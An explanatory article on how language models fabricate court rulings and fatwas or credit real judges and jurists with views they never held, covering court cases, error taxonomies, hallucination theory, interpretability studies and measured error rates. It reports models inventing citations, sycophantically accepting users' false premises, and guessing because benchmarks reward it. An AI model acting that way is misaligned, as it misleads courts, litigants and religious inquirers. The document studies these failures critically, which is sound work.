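# Fabricated Rulings and Misattributed Opinions in the Output of Language Models

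## What counts as a fabricated ruling or a misattributed opinion?

Language models sometimes credit a real judge, court or religious scholar with a ruling or opinion they never gave. *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment of the High Court in London, describes one example. Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and QNB Capital for £89.4 million, and he asked the court to set aside an order made by Mrs Justice Dias. Of the 45 citations in the papers on his side, 18 were to cases that do not exist, including a decision attributed to Mrs Justice Dias herself. Al-Haroun said he had collected the citations using public AI tools, legal search engines and online sources. His solicitor relied on that research without checking it.

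A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Predicting text does not include checking whether it is true, so the output can be fluent but wrong. *Hallucination* is the usual term for output that is false or unsupported but reads as fact.

The definition of that term is contested and depends on the field, according to Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) in *IslamicLegalBench*, a test of what models know about Islamic law. It may mean an invented case in a court, or, in Islamic law, an invented fatwa (a qualified jurist's non-binding answer to a question of religious law) or an opinion credited to the wrong scholar. The choice of definition affects how many errors a study counts. When Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often ChatGPT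 models hallucinate legal citations, they counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference number. They treated a real case cited for something it does not contain as correct, so they describe their figures as a lower bound.

*Fabrication* means producing a ruling, case, quotation or source that does not exist. *Misattribution* means crediting a real person, court, school or text with a statement or view that it did not make or hold. Some outputs are both, such as the fake Dias decision, which carried a real judge's name.

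### Who, what and where

Any attribution contains three claims that a reader can check separately: who spoke, what they held, and where they said it. A brief in an Arizona disability-benefits case shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona checked each of the brief's 19 citations in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2025).

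One citation was wrong only about the page. The lawyer cited page 1287 of *Smolen v. Chater* for a point that the court found in a footnote on page 1284. Another citation was wrong about what the case said. *Trevizo v. Berryhill* is a real decision of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, but it contains no requirement to consider whether an impairment waxes and wanes, which is the point the lawyer cited it for. A third citation was wrong about whose words it quoted. The lawyer quoted *Brown-Hunter v. Colvin* almost word for word but did not properly credit language that the Ninth Circuit was itself quoting, so the words were attributed to the Ninth Circuit. The court thought this error was too small to punish.

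Three of the citations were to decisions of the Arizona court itself that do not exist, though their docket numbers ended in the initials of actual judges, such as MTL for Michael T. Liburdi. The lawyer conceded that AI had likely fabricated the citations.

The court found only five to seven of the brief's 19 citations sound. Three of the others were to invented cases, and the remaining nine to eleven were to real cases but had something else wrong with them. Checking only whether each case existed would have missed most of the faulty citations.

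### Five types of citation error, and two more

American lawyers cite a decision by its name and its place in a *reporter*, a published series of decisions. The reference 15 F.3d 1338 means volume 15 of the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, starting at page 1338. Many decisions also have a number in Westlaw, a subscription database. A *pincite* adds the exact page on which the point appears. Liu and colleagues used court cases about hallucinated citations to sort the errors into five types, according to which of these pieces is false.

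| Type | What is false | Example from Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-existent citation | There is no such case | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
| Mismatched case name | The name belongs to one real case and the reference to another | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* under the Westlaw number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
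| Incorrect pincite | The case is right, the page is wrong | A constructed example: page 514 of a decision becomes page 511 |
| Verbatim misquote | The words in quotation marks are not in the source | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a Supreme Court decision, for a sentence on courts' power to police themselves that is not there |
| Content misrepresentation | The case is real but does not support the point | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact defamatory words, which the decision does not discuss |

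One citation can go wrong in several of these ways at once, and some real errors sit between the rows. In *Ayinde*, which the High Court heard together with Al-Haroun's case, a barrister cited a ruling called *El Gendi v Camden* under the number [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin). The number is genuine and belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates. The name belongs to no case at all. Since Liu and colleagues define a mismatch as two real cases crossed with each other, *El Gendi* is half mismatch and half invention. (The barrister denied using generative AI, and the court never established where the case came from.)

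Misquotation and misrepresentation are easy to confuse, and correcting one can leave the other in place. Liu and colleagues built test examples of misquotation by replacing a word or two with synonyms, which made the quotation inaccurate but kept its meaning. The errors in real filings are often worse. In a case before the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025), a petitioner attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to a decision called *Deutsch*. The judge could not find that sentence in *Deutsch* or in any other case, and *Deutsch* concerned a request for an arrest warrant. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, before the same court, the defendants found fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and hallucinated propositions in a single brief. According to the commentator Markus Brinsa in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the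 lawyer then removed the false quotation marks but left the false propositions. That edit turns a misquotation into a plain misrepresentation, which a reader can no longer expose by searching for the quoted words. Automated checkers also find some of these types of error much more easily than others.

Two further errors belong on the list, though in both the statement itself can be genuine. The first is confusing a majority opinion with a dissent. Appeal judges sit in panels, and the majority decides the case. A judge who disagrees may write a dissent, which decides nothing. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, used a model to generate false claims about decisions of New York's highest court, to test whether other models would notice. One of their methods, "Authority Swap", attributes the majority's view to a dissenting judge or the dissent's view to the majority. A reader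 who searches the decision for the view will find it there, and will notice the mistake only by also checking whose opinion it appears in.

Demir and Canbaz also separate claims that a decision contradicts from claims that it does not address. This distinction is useful beyond dissents, because reporting the opposite of what a court ruled is a different mistake from attributing to it a view on something it never discussed.

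The other missing error comes from Islamic law, where jurists belong to schools (*madhhabs*), each with its own methods and settled positions. The four main Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and their rulings differ on everyday matters. For example, the Shafi'i school holds that a man who touches the bare skin of a woman he could lawfully marry must renew his ritual washing before he prays, while the Hanafi school holds that an ordinary touch makes no difference. If someone asks a model for the Hanafi ruling and it gives the Shafi'i one, the ruling is real but attributed to the wrong school. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of Islamic knowledge, lists this "madhab confusion" among the recurring errors on its law questions.

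### Why the name matters

In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, courts follow precedent. The part of an earlier decision that counts as precedent is its *holding*, the point of law that the court decided, as distinct from its passing remarks or a dissent. A lawyer who cites a holding is arguing that a judge should rule the same way because a particular court has already done so. If that court did not, the argument fails, even if the proposition sounds sensible.

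The barrister in *Ayinde* maintained that her legal principles were sound and that real cases could have supported them. Her side compared the fake citations to a wrong label on a tin with the right food inside. The High Court answered that this "entirely misses the point". A bad citation does not make a true proposition false, but a judge reads citations because the lawyer's word is not enough, and a false one gives the judge no authority to rely on. The barrister had also misstated the law. She wrote that the Housing Act *requires* a local authority to house a homeless applicant while it reviews its decision, but the Act provides only that the authority *may*. In the Arizona case, the lawyer made a milder version of the same argument when she offered to replace her bad citations with good ones. Quoting an earlier ruling from Alabama, the court attributed the existence of real support for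 a bogus citation to "a stroke of pure luck".

Authority works differently in Islamic law. A Muslim with a question about prayer or a contract may ask a *mufti*, a jurist qualified to issue fatwas. No court enforces the answer as a precedent. Its authority comes from the mufti's learning, the methods of a school of law, and the underlying sources, which Elmahjub and colleagues list as the Qur'an, the practice of the Prophet, scholarly consensus and reasoning by analogy. Much of what Muslims know of the Prophet's practice comes from *hadith*, reports of what he said or did. Scholars judge each report partly by its *isnad*, the chain of named people who handed it down. Who handed down a hadith and where it is recorded are therefore part of the evidence for it, in a way that a page number is not for a court's holding.

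This is why several writers treat invented scripture as more serious than other invented text. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, rank confident fabrication of sacred text as worse than ordinary hallucination. El Ganadi's practical reason, in *The Illusion of Knowledge*, is that a mistranslated hadith can corrupt the evidence on which later interpretation and legal reasoning rest. People who never saw the original mistake can then base many more rulings on it.

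*Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes disagreement among Islamic jurists, within reasonable bounds, as a normal and often productive result of principled interpretation. It also describes a distinction in classical theory between definitive evidence (*qat'i*) and presumptive evidence (*zanni*). A chatbot that reports "the Islamic ruling" on a disputed question attributes the view of one part of the tradition to the whole. A chatbot that presents a presumptive ruling as beyond dispute can misreport how firmly the jurist held it, even if it gets the jurist, the ruling and the book right.

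*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* proposes six categories of failure, each linking a concept from classical jurisprudence to a known class of machine-learning failure. The paper comes from *The 6th Muslims in ML (MusIML) Workshop* (2026) at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The legal concepts are transmission chains, schools of law, grades of certainty and the institutional authority of scholars, and the machine-learning failures concern reliability, calibration and alignment. For example, classical jurists distinguished presumptive rulings from definitive ones. A model that delivers a presumptive ruling in the tone of a definitive one has a problem with *calibration*, the match between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right. The taxonomy is a proposal with a research agenda, so it is better evidence of what to look for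 than of how often each failure happens.

### Error, careless reliance and deliberate fabrication

All of these categories describe the text, not what the person who passed it on knew or did. The same invented case can reach a court in three different ways.

*Honest error* is a mistake by someone who took reasonable care. Such mistakes long predate chatbots. Liu and colleagues' checking program found more than ten citation typos in briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021. *Careless reliance* means passing on a model's output that one believes is true but has not checked. *Deliberate fabrication* means presenting an authority that one knows is false or does not honestly believe is real. Only careless reliance and deliberate fabrication are misuse.

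Courts draw the line at different points along this range. In England, a person is in contempt of court only if they know the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true, so negligence is not enough. In American federal courts, a lawyer's signature certifies under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The Arizona court applied an objective test under that rule, which did not require bad faith, so careless reliance was enough for a violation.

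The fake Dias decision was a case of carelessness. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not known it was fake, and remarked that a deliberate attempt to deceive a judge with an imaginary ruling of the judge's own "was always going to fail". In a deliberate case, an English barrister served a prison sentence for arranging for someone else to put a fake authority before a court, and he was disbarred in 2008. That case did not involve AI.

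Carelessness can also turn into more serious misconduct after the filing. Judge Choe-Groves (2026), in the federal court in Delaware, declined to punish a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review. She contrasted him with a lawyer in an earlier case who had kept silent despite knowing that the full text of a fake decision could not be found.

The line between honest error and careless reliance has also moved, because reasonable care depends on what people know. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in February that if ignorance of the risks had ever excused a lawyer who filed unverified AI text, it no longer did. That standard applies to lawyers. Liu and colleagues point out that people who represent themselves often do not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and rarely have access to the commercial databases where they could look one up.

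## Why do language models credit people with views they never held?

Researchers have proposed several causes for false attributions. Mathematical proofs about simplified models support some of them, experiments support others, and the rest are still conjecture. Most of the experiments used birthdays, film casts, athletes or scientists, so applying their results to judges and jurists is an inference.

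### True parts, false combination

In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, models learn to predict text, which favours output that resembles the training text. Legal citations follow much the same pattern. A model can learn that pattern without storing which names go with which numbers, and it will then produce correctly formatted citations to cases that don't exist. The invented Arizona decisions in *Mavy*, whose docket numbers ended in real judges' initials, look like this kind of error, though that is a guess about one case.

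Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained a *bigram* model, which stores only how often one item follows another, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. To write a new record, the model picks a first item and then draws each next item from those that followed the previous one in training. Every neighbouring pair in its output therefore comes from a true record, but the whole record can still be false, for example when it puts an actor in a film that only the co-star appeared in. A citation could go wrong in the same way, by naming a judge who sat on the court that decided the case but had no part in it. Chatbots use far more context than one previous item, so the bigram model illustrates the process but is not evidence about them.

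In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search. Each model gave a different title, all plausible for a machine learning researcher, and each got the year wrong. Two also named the wrong university.

It is tempting to blame such errors on the habit of producing one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues think this is the wrong culprit, since people also speak one word at a time. They argue that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language at all, and they support this with a proof that compares writing with checking. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are random plausible falsehoods, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if the probability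 it assigns to that statement exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. If |V| is the number of valid ones, then:

share of false output ≥ 2 × share of items sorted wrongly − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at that cutoff, and pretraining tends to make it small. When falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, |V|/|E| is small too. So a model that cannot tell a judge's real opinions from plausible fakes will write fakes, at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which it mistakes one for the other.

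The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, and models repeat some of them. If websites credit a judge with a line the judge never wrote, a model can learn the misattribution from them.

### Facts that appear only once

Some attributions are hard to classify as true or false because nothing about the person predicts the view. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes Kalai and Vempala's distinction between *arbitrary* facts, which a model can learn only from observations, and *systematic* facts, which follow from rules. A birthday is an arbitrary fact. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved that rare arbitrary facts set a lower bound on a model's error rate. The 2025 paper extended the proof to cover questions and the answer "I don't know".

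A little-read provincial judge may have a ruling on a question of sales law that appears in the training text exactly once. Such one-off attributions help estimate how much the text lacks. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample made up of items that occur only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one the sample lacks. If 20% of the attributions in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of the attributions in the wider literature are probably missing from it. A calibrated model gives about that much probability to statements outside its training text. Few of the plausible statements outside that text are true, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

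The exact statement, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

share of false answers ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share whose question occurs only once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose N is 100 million, s is 20%, and every question asks which page of a 500-page book contains a jurist's ruling, so m is 499. The corrections are then about 0.4 and 1.5 percentage points, so the floor is about 18%, minus any miscalibration.

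If the question is only whether the jurist allowed or forbade something, there is one wrong answer, so 2/m equals 2, the floor drops far below zero, and the theorem gives no information. Even with the five grades that classical jurists used, from obligatory to forbidden, there are only four wrong answers, and the correction is 50 percentage points. The rare-fact bound therefore explains invented page references much better than reversed rulings. (A separate theorem in the same paper covers questions with few options, but it ties errors to the quality of the model and not to rarity.) *Innovation* (2026) identifies a related limit in the original version of the bound, which gives no information once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements outside it.

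A jurist's view is also only partly arbitrary, because he belongs to a school. A model trained on plenty of Maliki law could infer most of a Maliki judge's positions correctly without any text by him, but it would go wrong where he departed from his school. This is conjecture, but one result from Elmahjub and colleagues' test of models on Islamic law fits the distinction between inference and recall. Models did worse on tasks that required exact text, such as listing the conditions of a contract, than on tasks that experts consider harder but that leave room for general reasoning.

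Miao and Kearns tested the bound. In the film data, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of one-off facts increased from 0% to 100%. They then trained four small transformer models, the type of network that chatbots use, on 10,000 synthetic biographies and varied how often each one appeared. The models again made fewer false statements when there were fewer one-offs.

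They also tested the role of calibration. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made one model, T5-Small, overconfident about those examples and cut its false statements by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, though early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The link between rarity and error looks solid in these experiments, but the effect of deliberate miscalibration depends on the model and the timing. All four models are tiny by current standards, and the biographies were much more orderly than a large collection of legal texts.

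*PhantomBench* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found large models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in training text. In its own tests, models treated nonexistent concepts much like rare ones.

Rarity does not easily explain the most notorious error, the invented reference. Authors, publishers and libraries repeat the details of a publication in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training text, yet models have often made them up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) raise this problem themselves in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They suggest that the network may simply be a poor substitute for a database of titles, even if the training text contains all the right entries. Leading court decisions are also repeated often, because later courts cite them, so if a model garbles one, rarity is probably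 not the reason.

### Grading that rewards a guess

The floor on errors applies to models straight out of pretraining. Later training could in principle remove these errors, since a system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers put models through a second stage, *post-training*, partly for this purpose. Kalai and colleagues think false answers persist after this stage largely because of how the field grades its models.

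Suppose a model has a 30% chance of correctly naming the judge who wrote an opinion. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing earns 0.3 points on average. Even with a 1% chance of being right, the model would score higher on average by guessing than by leaving the answer blank.

Suppose an examiner chooses a threshold t and deducts t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with confidence p then has an expected score of p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

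| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average value of a guess at 30% confidence | Average value of a guess at 80% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The 2026 paper has 3.)

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from influential public rankings and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

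The 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini therefore ranks first by accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped declining and moved ahead, with 21.8% right against o4-mini's 20.2%.

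In a further test, four leading models of the time answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 under scoring that deducted a point for each wrong answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safer version.

The arithmetic is correct, and the benchmarks do reward guessing, but it is less certain that they caused the guessing. The experiments changed the instructions and the scoring for finished models. They did not test the cause directly by training two copies of one model under different grading rules. The causal claim is plausible, but it rests on incentives, since developers choose among models and training methods by these scores.

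### A familiar name

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied what makes one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answer a question or decline. They worked with *features*, patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and tested a feature's role by turning it up or down. One group of features, which they labelled "can't answer", appears to be active by default whenever a user asks the model a question.

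When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the unfamiliar name left the model's "can't answer" features on, and the model declined to answer. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered basketball. The researchers then asked about Batkin again with the familiarity features artificially switched on, and the model named a sport, seemingly at random.

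The researchers also asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, the model declined. The familiarity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined for him too. They think the model recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off its tendency to decline, and then produced the most likely paper for someone like him.

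This experimental evidence concerns almost exactly the error at issue, crediting a real person with someone else's work, but it comes from one model and a handful of prompts. The researchers needed strong interventions to get clear effects, and turning on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

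If the account is right, fame can make a false attribution more likely, because an obscure name has a chance of triggering a refusal. The worst case would be a jurist whose name appears often in the training text but whose books are mostly missing from it. These studies didn't test that prediction on jurists, but other work supports its first half, that a model can be familiar with a name without knowing much about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) separates a Polish language model's familiarity with a name from the reliability of the facts it then gives. A measure of the model's internal activity distinguished familiar real names from unfamiliar real ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The tests of what the model went on to say covered only athletes.

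Caution varies widely between models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that refusals were common for little-known people and close to zero for universally known ones, but only some models refused. The others wrote a confident biography for every name. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a similar spread among 57 models asked to classify invented species of microbe, with a prompt that explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The best model treated 0.5% of the invented names as real, and the worst 92%.

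Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe the same decision differently. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start something like "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average score of 0.81 on the same scale, but the tendency to answer was still stronger in 27% of the unanswerable cases. A small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, drove the decision. Those that promoted answering acted in the earlier layers of the network, and those that promoted abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the result.

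Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge. Amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold left the number of unsupported answers largely unchanged, which complicates the idea that the late signal is merely too weak. Their account also differs from Anthropic's. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline by default unless recognition overrides that default, while in these ten models the push to answer comes first. Different models may work differently, and the questions were not mainly about named people. Both studies found that a model can contain a usable warning signal and answer anyway.

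Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, dispute more directly that missing knowledge explains every error. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a short biography that fitted both, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist it described. Without web search, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.23% of cases. The models made many of these errors despite giving the relevant facts correctly when asked for them separately.

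Hu and colleagues explain that a strong association from training overrides the detail that should decide the answer. For example, a question may describe a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offer a choice between Einstein and Fermi. A model may still choose Einstein because the words "special relativity" are so closely tied to him. Hu and colleagues also derive this mathematically, but they assume that the wording of the question does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiment is stronger evidence. In a legal case of the same error, a model would credit a minority view to the most famous jurist associated with the topic, even though it can state that jurist's real position when asked for it alone.

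Further training on specialist texts can supply knowledge a model lacks, but it can also introduce errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments with invented biographies in which training on new facts changed how much a model attended to a person's name as it began to state a fact about them. The resulting errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. The experiments did not use legal text, but fatwas and judgments contain many stock phrases, so developers who train models on them have some reason to check for such errors.

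### An attribution that the question supplies

Sometimes the user makes the misattribution first. If someone asks why a judge dissented in a case when the judge did not, a model that accepts the premise has to invent the reasons. Elmahjub and colleagues found that most of the models they tested often accepted false premises about Islamic law.

The usual explanation is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, attributes it to post-training, in which developers commonly adjust a model according to which answers people prefer. This makes the model more helpful but less likely to contradict anyone. That would explain why a model accepts an attribution it could have rejected.

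Ignorance may also be a cause. A model with no information about a Hanbali jurist's view has no basis for correcting a user who misstates it. Elmahjub and colleagues found a correlation of −0.87, across nine models, between how often a model accepted false premises and how well it did overall. Ignorance could explain this, but the developers of the better models could also have trained them more thoroughly on the law and on disagreeing politely. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the acceptance of false premises by 3.49 percentage points, which suggests that ignorance is not the only cause, since worked examples do not remove knowledge from a model.

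Anthropic's results suggest a third possible explanation. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also active when the model corrects or questions the premise of a user's question. If a familiar name suppresses those features, the model should find it harder to reject a false premise about a famous judge than one about an unknown judge. This is an inference from the researchers' description of the features, and they did not demonstrate it. The method of Hu and colleagues could help distinguish these explanations. A researcher would ask a model what a jurist held, then ask a question that presupposes the opposite, and count how often the model answered the first question correctly but still accepted the false premise in the second. Until someone does this for legal and religious attributions, the causes of the error remain largely conjectural.

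### A document with several voices

Many legal and religious tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the tool fetches documents and the model answers from them. The model then no longer has to rely on memory for who held what, but it does have to work out who is speaking, which is often difficult in legal writing. A judgment summarises each party's argument, describes the lower court's decision and quotes earlier cases, and a dissent may follow. Books of Islamic law often set out rival opinions before the author gives his own. The rejected views use the same vocabulary as the ruling and may match a user's question just as well. Retrieval tools also commonly pass the model short passages instead of whole documents, which can cut off the heading or opening words that identify the speaker.

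That explanation is plausible but mostly conjecture, though the available experiments bear on parts of it. When Demir and Canbaz gave models the full text of each New York decision, the models still accepted some claims that the decision did not support. Lost headings cannot explain those errors, because nothing was missing. The models had more trouble with claims that the decision never addressed than with claims that it contradicted, perhaps because a contradiction gives them a specific sentence to find. However, the models were checking claims, not writing summaries, and they might make different mistakes when they write.

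Two of the three question sets that Nguyen and colleagues used also supplied documents. In one, the passage did not contain the answer to some of the questions, and in the other, the researchers had removed a document needed for the answer. The models still answered some of these questions. The weakest separation in the study, 0.64, came from a small Llama model on the first of these sets, so whether the passage contained the answer made only a modest difference to how likely that model was to give one.

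Associations learned in training can also override the text a model is given. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions like whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but most text associates short distances with walking. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. The questions involved no legal documents, but by the same process a model could read a line in a dissent and credit it to the better-known judge who wrote for the majority.

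Search doesn't fix the grading problem either. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing conclusive, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing.

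## How often do models invent or misstate legal authorities?

Published error rates range from above 90% to almost zero. Much of that spread comes from differences between old and new models, and much from differences in what each study counted as an error. In at least one large test, the best models now rarely invent sections of statutes. There is much weaker evidence that models have stopped misstating what real authorities say.

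### The first large measurement

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions about American federal cases. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts and wrote fourteen types of question, ranging from which court decided a case to what the court held. On questions with an answer on record, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

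To test misattribution directly, the researchers asked the models who wrote the court's opinion. The models named the wrong judge in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the court. Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 tended to name Justice McLean, who is better known for his dissents than for his majority opinions. The researchers also asked about dissents by judges who had not dissented. GPT-4 accepted the false premise for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases. Llama 2 almost never accepted it, but often only because it denied that a real case or judge existed.

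Small changes in the prompt could greatly change the rate of false quotations. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a quotation from an appeals decision without giving it any examples, they recorded almost no false ones. When they put three worked examples in the prompt first, essentially every quotation was false. They count a refusal as a non-error, so the examples probably led the model to invent quotations where it had earlier refused to give one.

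Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) reported that models were wrong about a court's core ruling at least 75% of the time. The article covered an early version of the study, which did not include GPT-4. In the final version, the error rate ranged from 60% for GPT-4 on Supreme Court cases to 95% for PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on appeals cases.

These figures come from an indirect test, because the researchers had no database of correct holdings. They asked each model the same question twice, for 100 cases at each level of court, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Dahl and colleagues call the result a lower bound because at least one of two contradictory answers must be false, and the test misses cases where both answers are consistent but wrong. Strictly, it is a lower bound on the share of pairs that contain a false answer. If a share q of single answers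 is false, a pair contains at least one false answer with probability 1 − (1 − q)², which reaches 60% when q is 37%.

The true rate was probably far above 37%. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers against Westlaw, one for each case, and confirmed only 42 as correct. They had favoured answers from pairs without a contradiction, and 115 of the 300 came from such pairs. At least 73 of those 115 were therefore wrong, even though the paired answers were consistent.

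The models did better on famous cases. Three of the four made errors much less often on the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court decisions than on the rest, and all four did worst on the district courts, where most federal cases begin. That fits the idea that rare facts are harder to learn. It's a problem for ordinary litigants, whose cases rarely depend on Supreme Court landmarks alone.

### Eight generations of ChatGPT

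Liu and colleagues measured the share of false citations in drafts, which is closer to what reaches a court than the answers to Dahl and colleagues' quiz questions. They collected filings in which AI had fabricated citations and reconstructed prompts that could have produced those filings. One prompt describes a woman's finances and asks for an objection, citing relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's view that she should pay the court's filing fees.

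The researchers gave the same 92 prompts to eight models that had each once been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The resulting drafts contained more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked them all in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from August 2024, and then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but it may be somewhat exaggerated because the best score among several releases is usually partly luck.

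All three rates understate errors in one respect, because a real case cited for a rule it does not contain counts as correct. Faulty citations to real cases can outnumber invented ones, as they did in the Arizona brief in *Mavy*.

The choice of prompts, however, may have raised the rate. Every prompt came from a filing in which AI had already fabricated something, so the subjects may be harder than average. The rate for legal drafting in general could therefore be lower than 6.57%.

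Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. The median case in GPT-3.5's drafts had more than 500 later citations, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. Less famous cases are harder to check, because a lawyer may remember what a landmark case held but has to find and read an obscure one, sometimes in a database that charges for access. Obscurity does not explain why GPT-5.1 invented more, however, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases of all and one of them had the lowest rate of invention.

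### From one citation to a whole document

A single false citation can get a filing into trouble, so the chance that a document contains at least one is often more useful to know than the rate per citation. If each of n citations is false with probability p, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a document with 15 citations, it is about 17% at GPT-4o's rate and 64% at GPT-5.1's.

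| Citations in the document | At 1.23% per citation | At 6.57% | At 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6% | 29% | 76% |
| 11 | 13% | 53% | 96% |
| 15 | 17% | 64% | 99% |
| 30 | 31% | 87% | over 99.9% |

(Fifteen is an illustrative number. The experiment's average was about 11, since 92 prompts and eight models make 736 drafts.)

The table shows why longer lists of citations can cancel out an improvement in the model. If GPT-5.1's rate of false citations fell by half but the number of citations doubled from 15 to 30, the chance of at least one being false would still be about 63%.

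The independence assumption doesn't account for clustering of false citations. A model probably knows some areas of law much better than others, so one false citation is a sign of others nearby. Suppose all the false citations fall in a quarter of the documents, where 26% of the citations are false. The overall rate is still 6.57%, but only about 25% of 15-citation documents contain a false citation, compared with 64% under independence. Those that do contain about four each.

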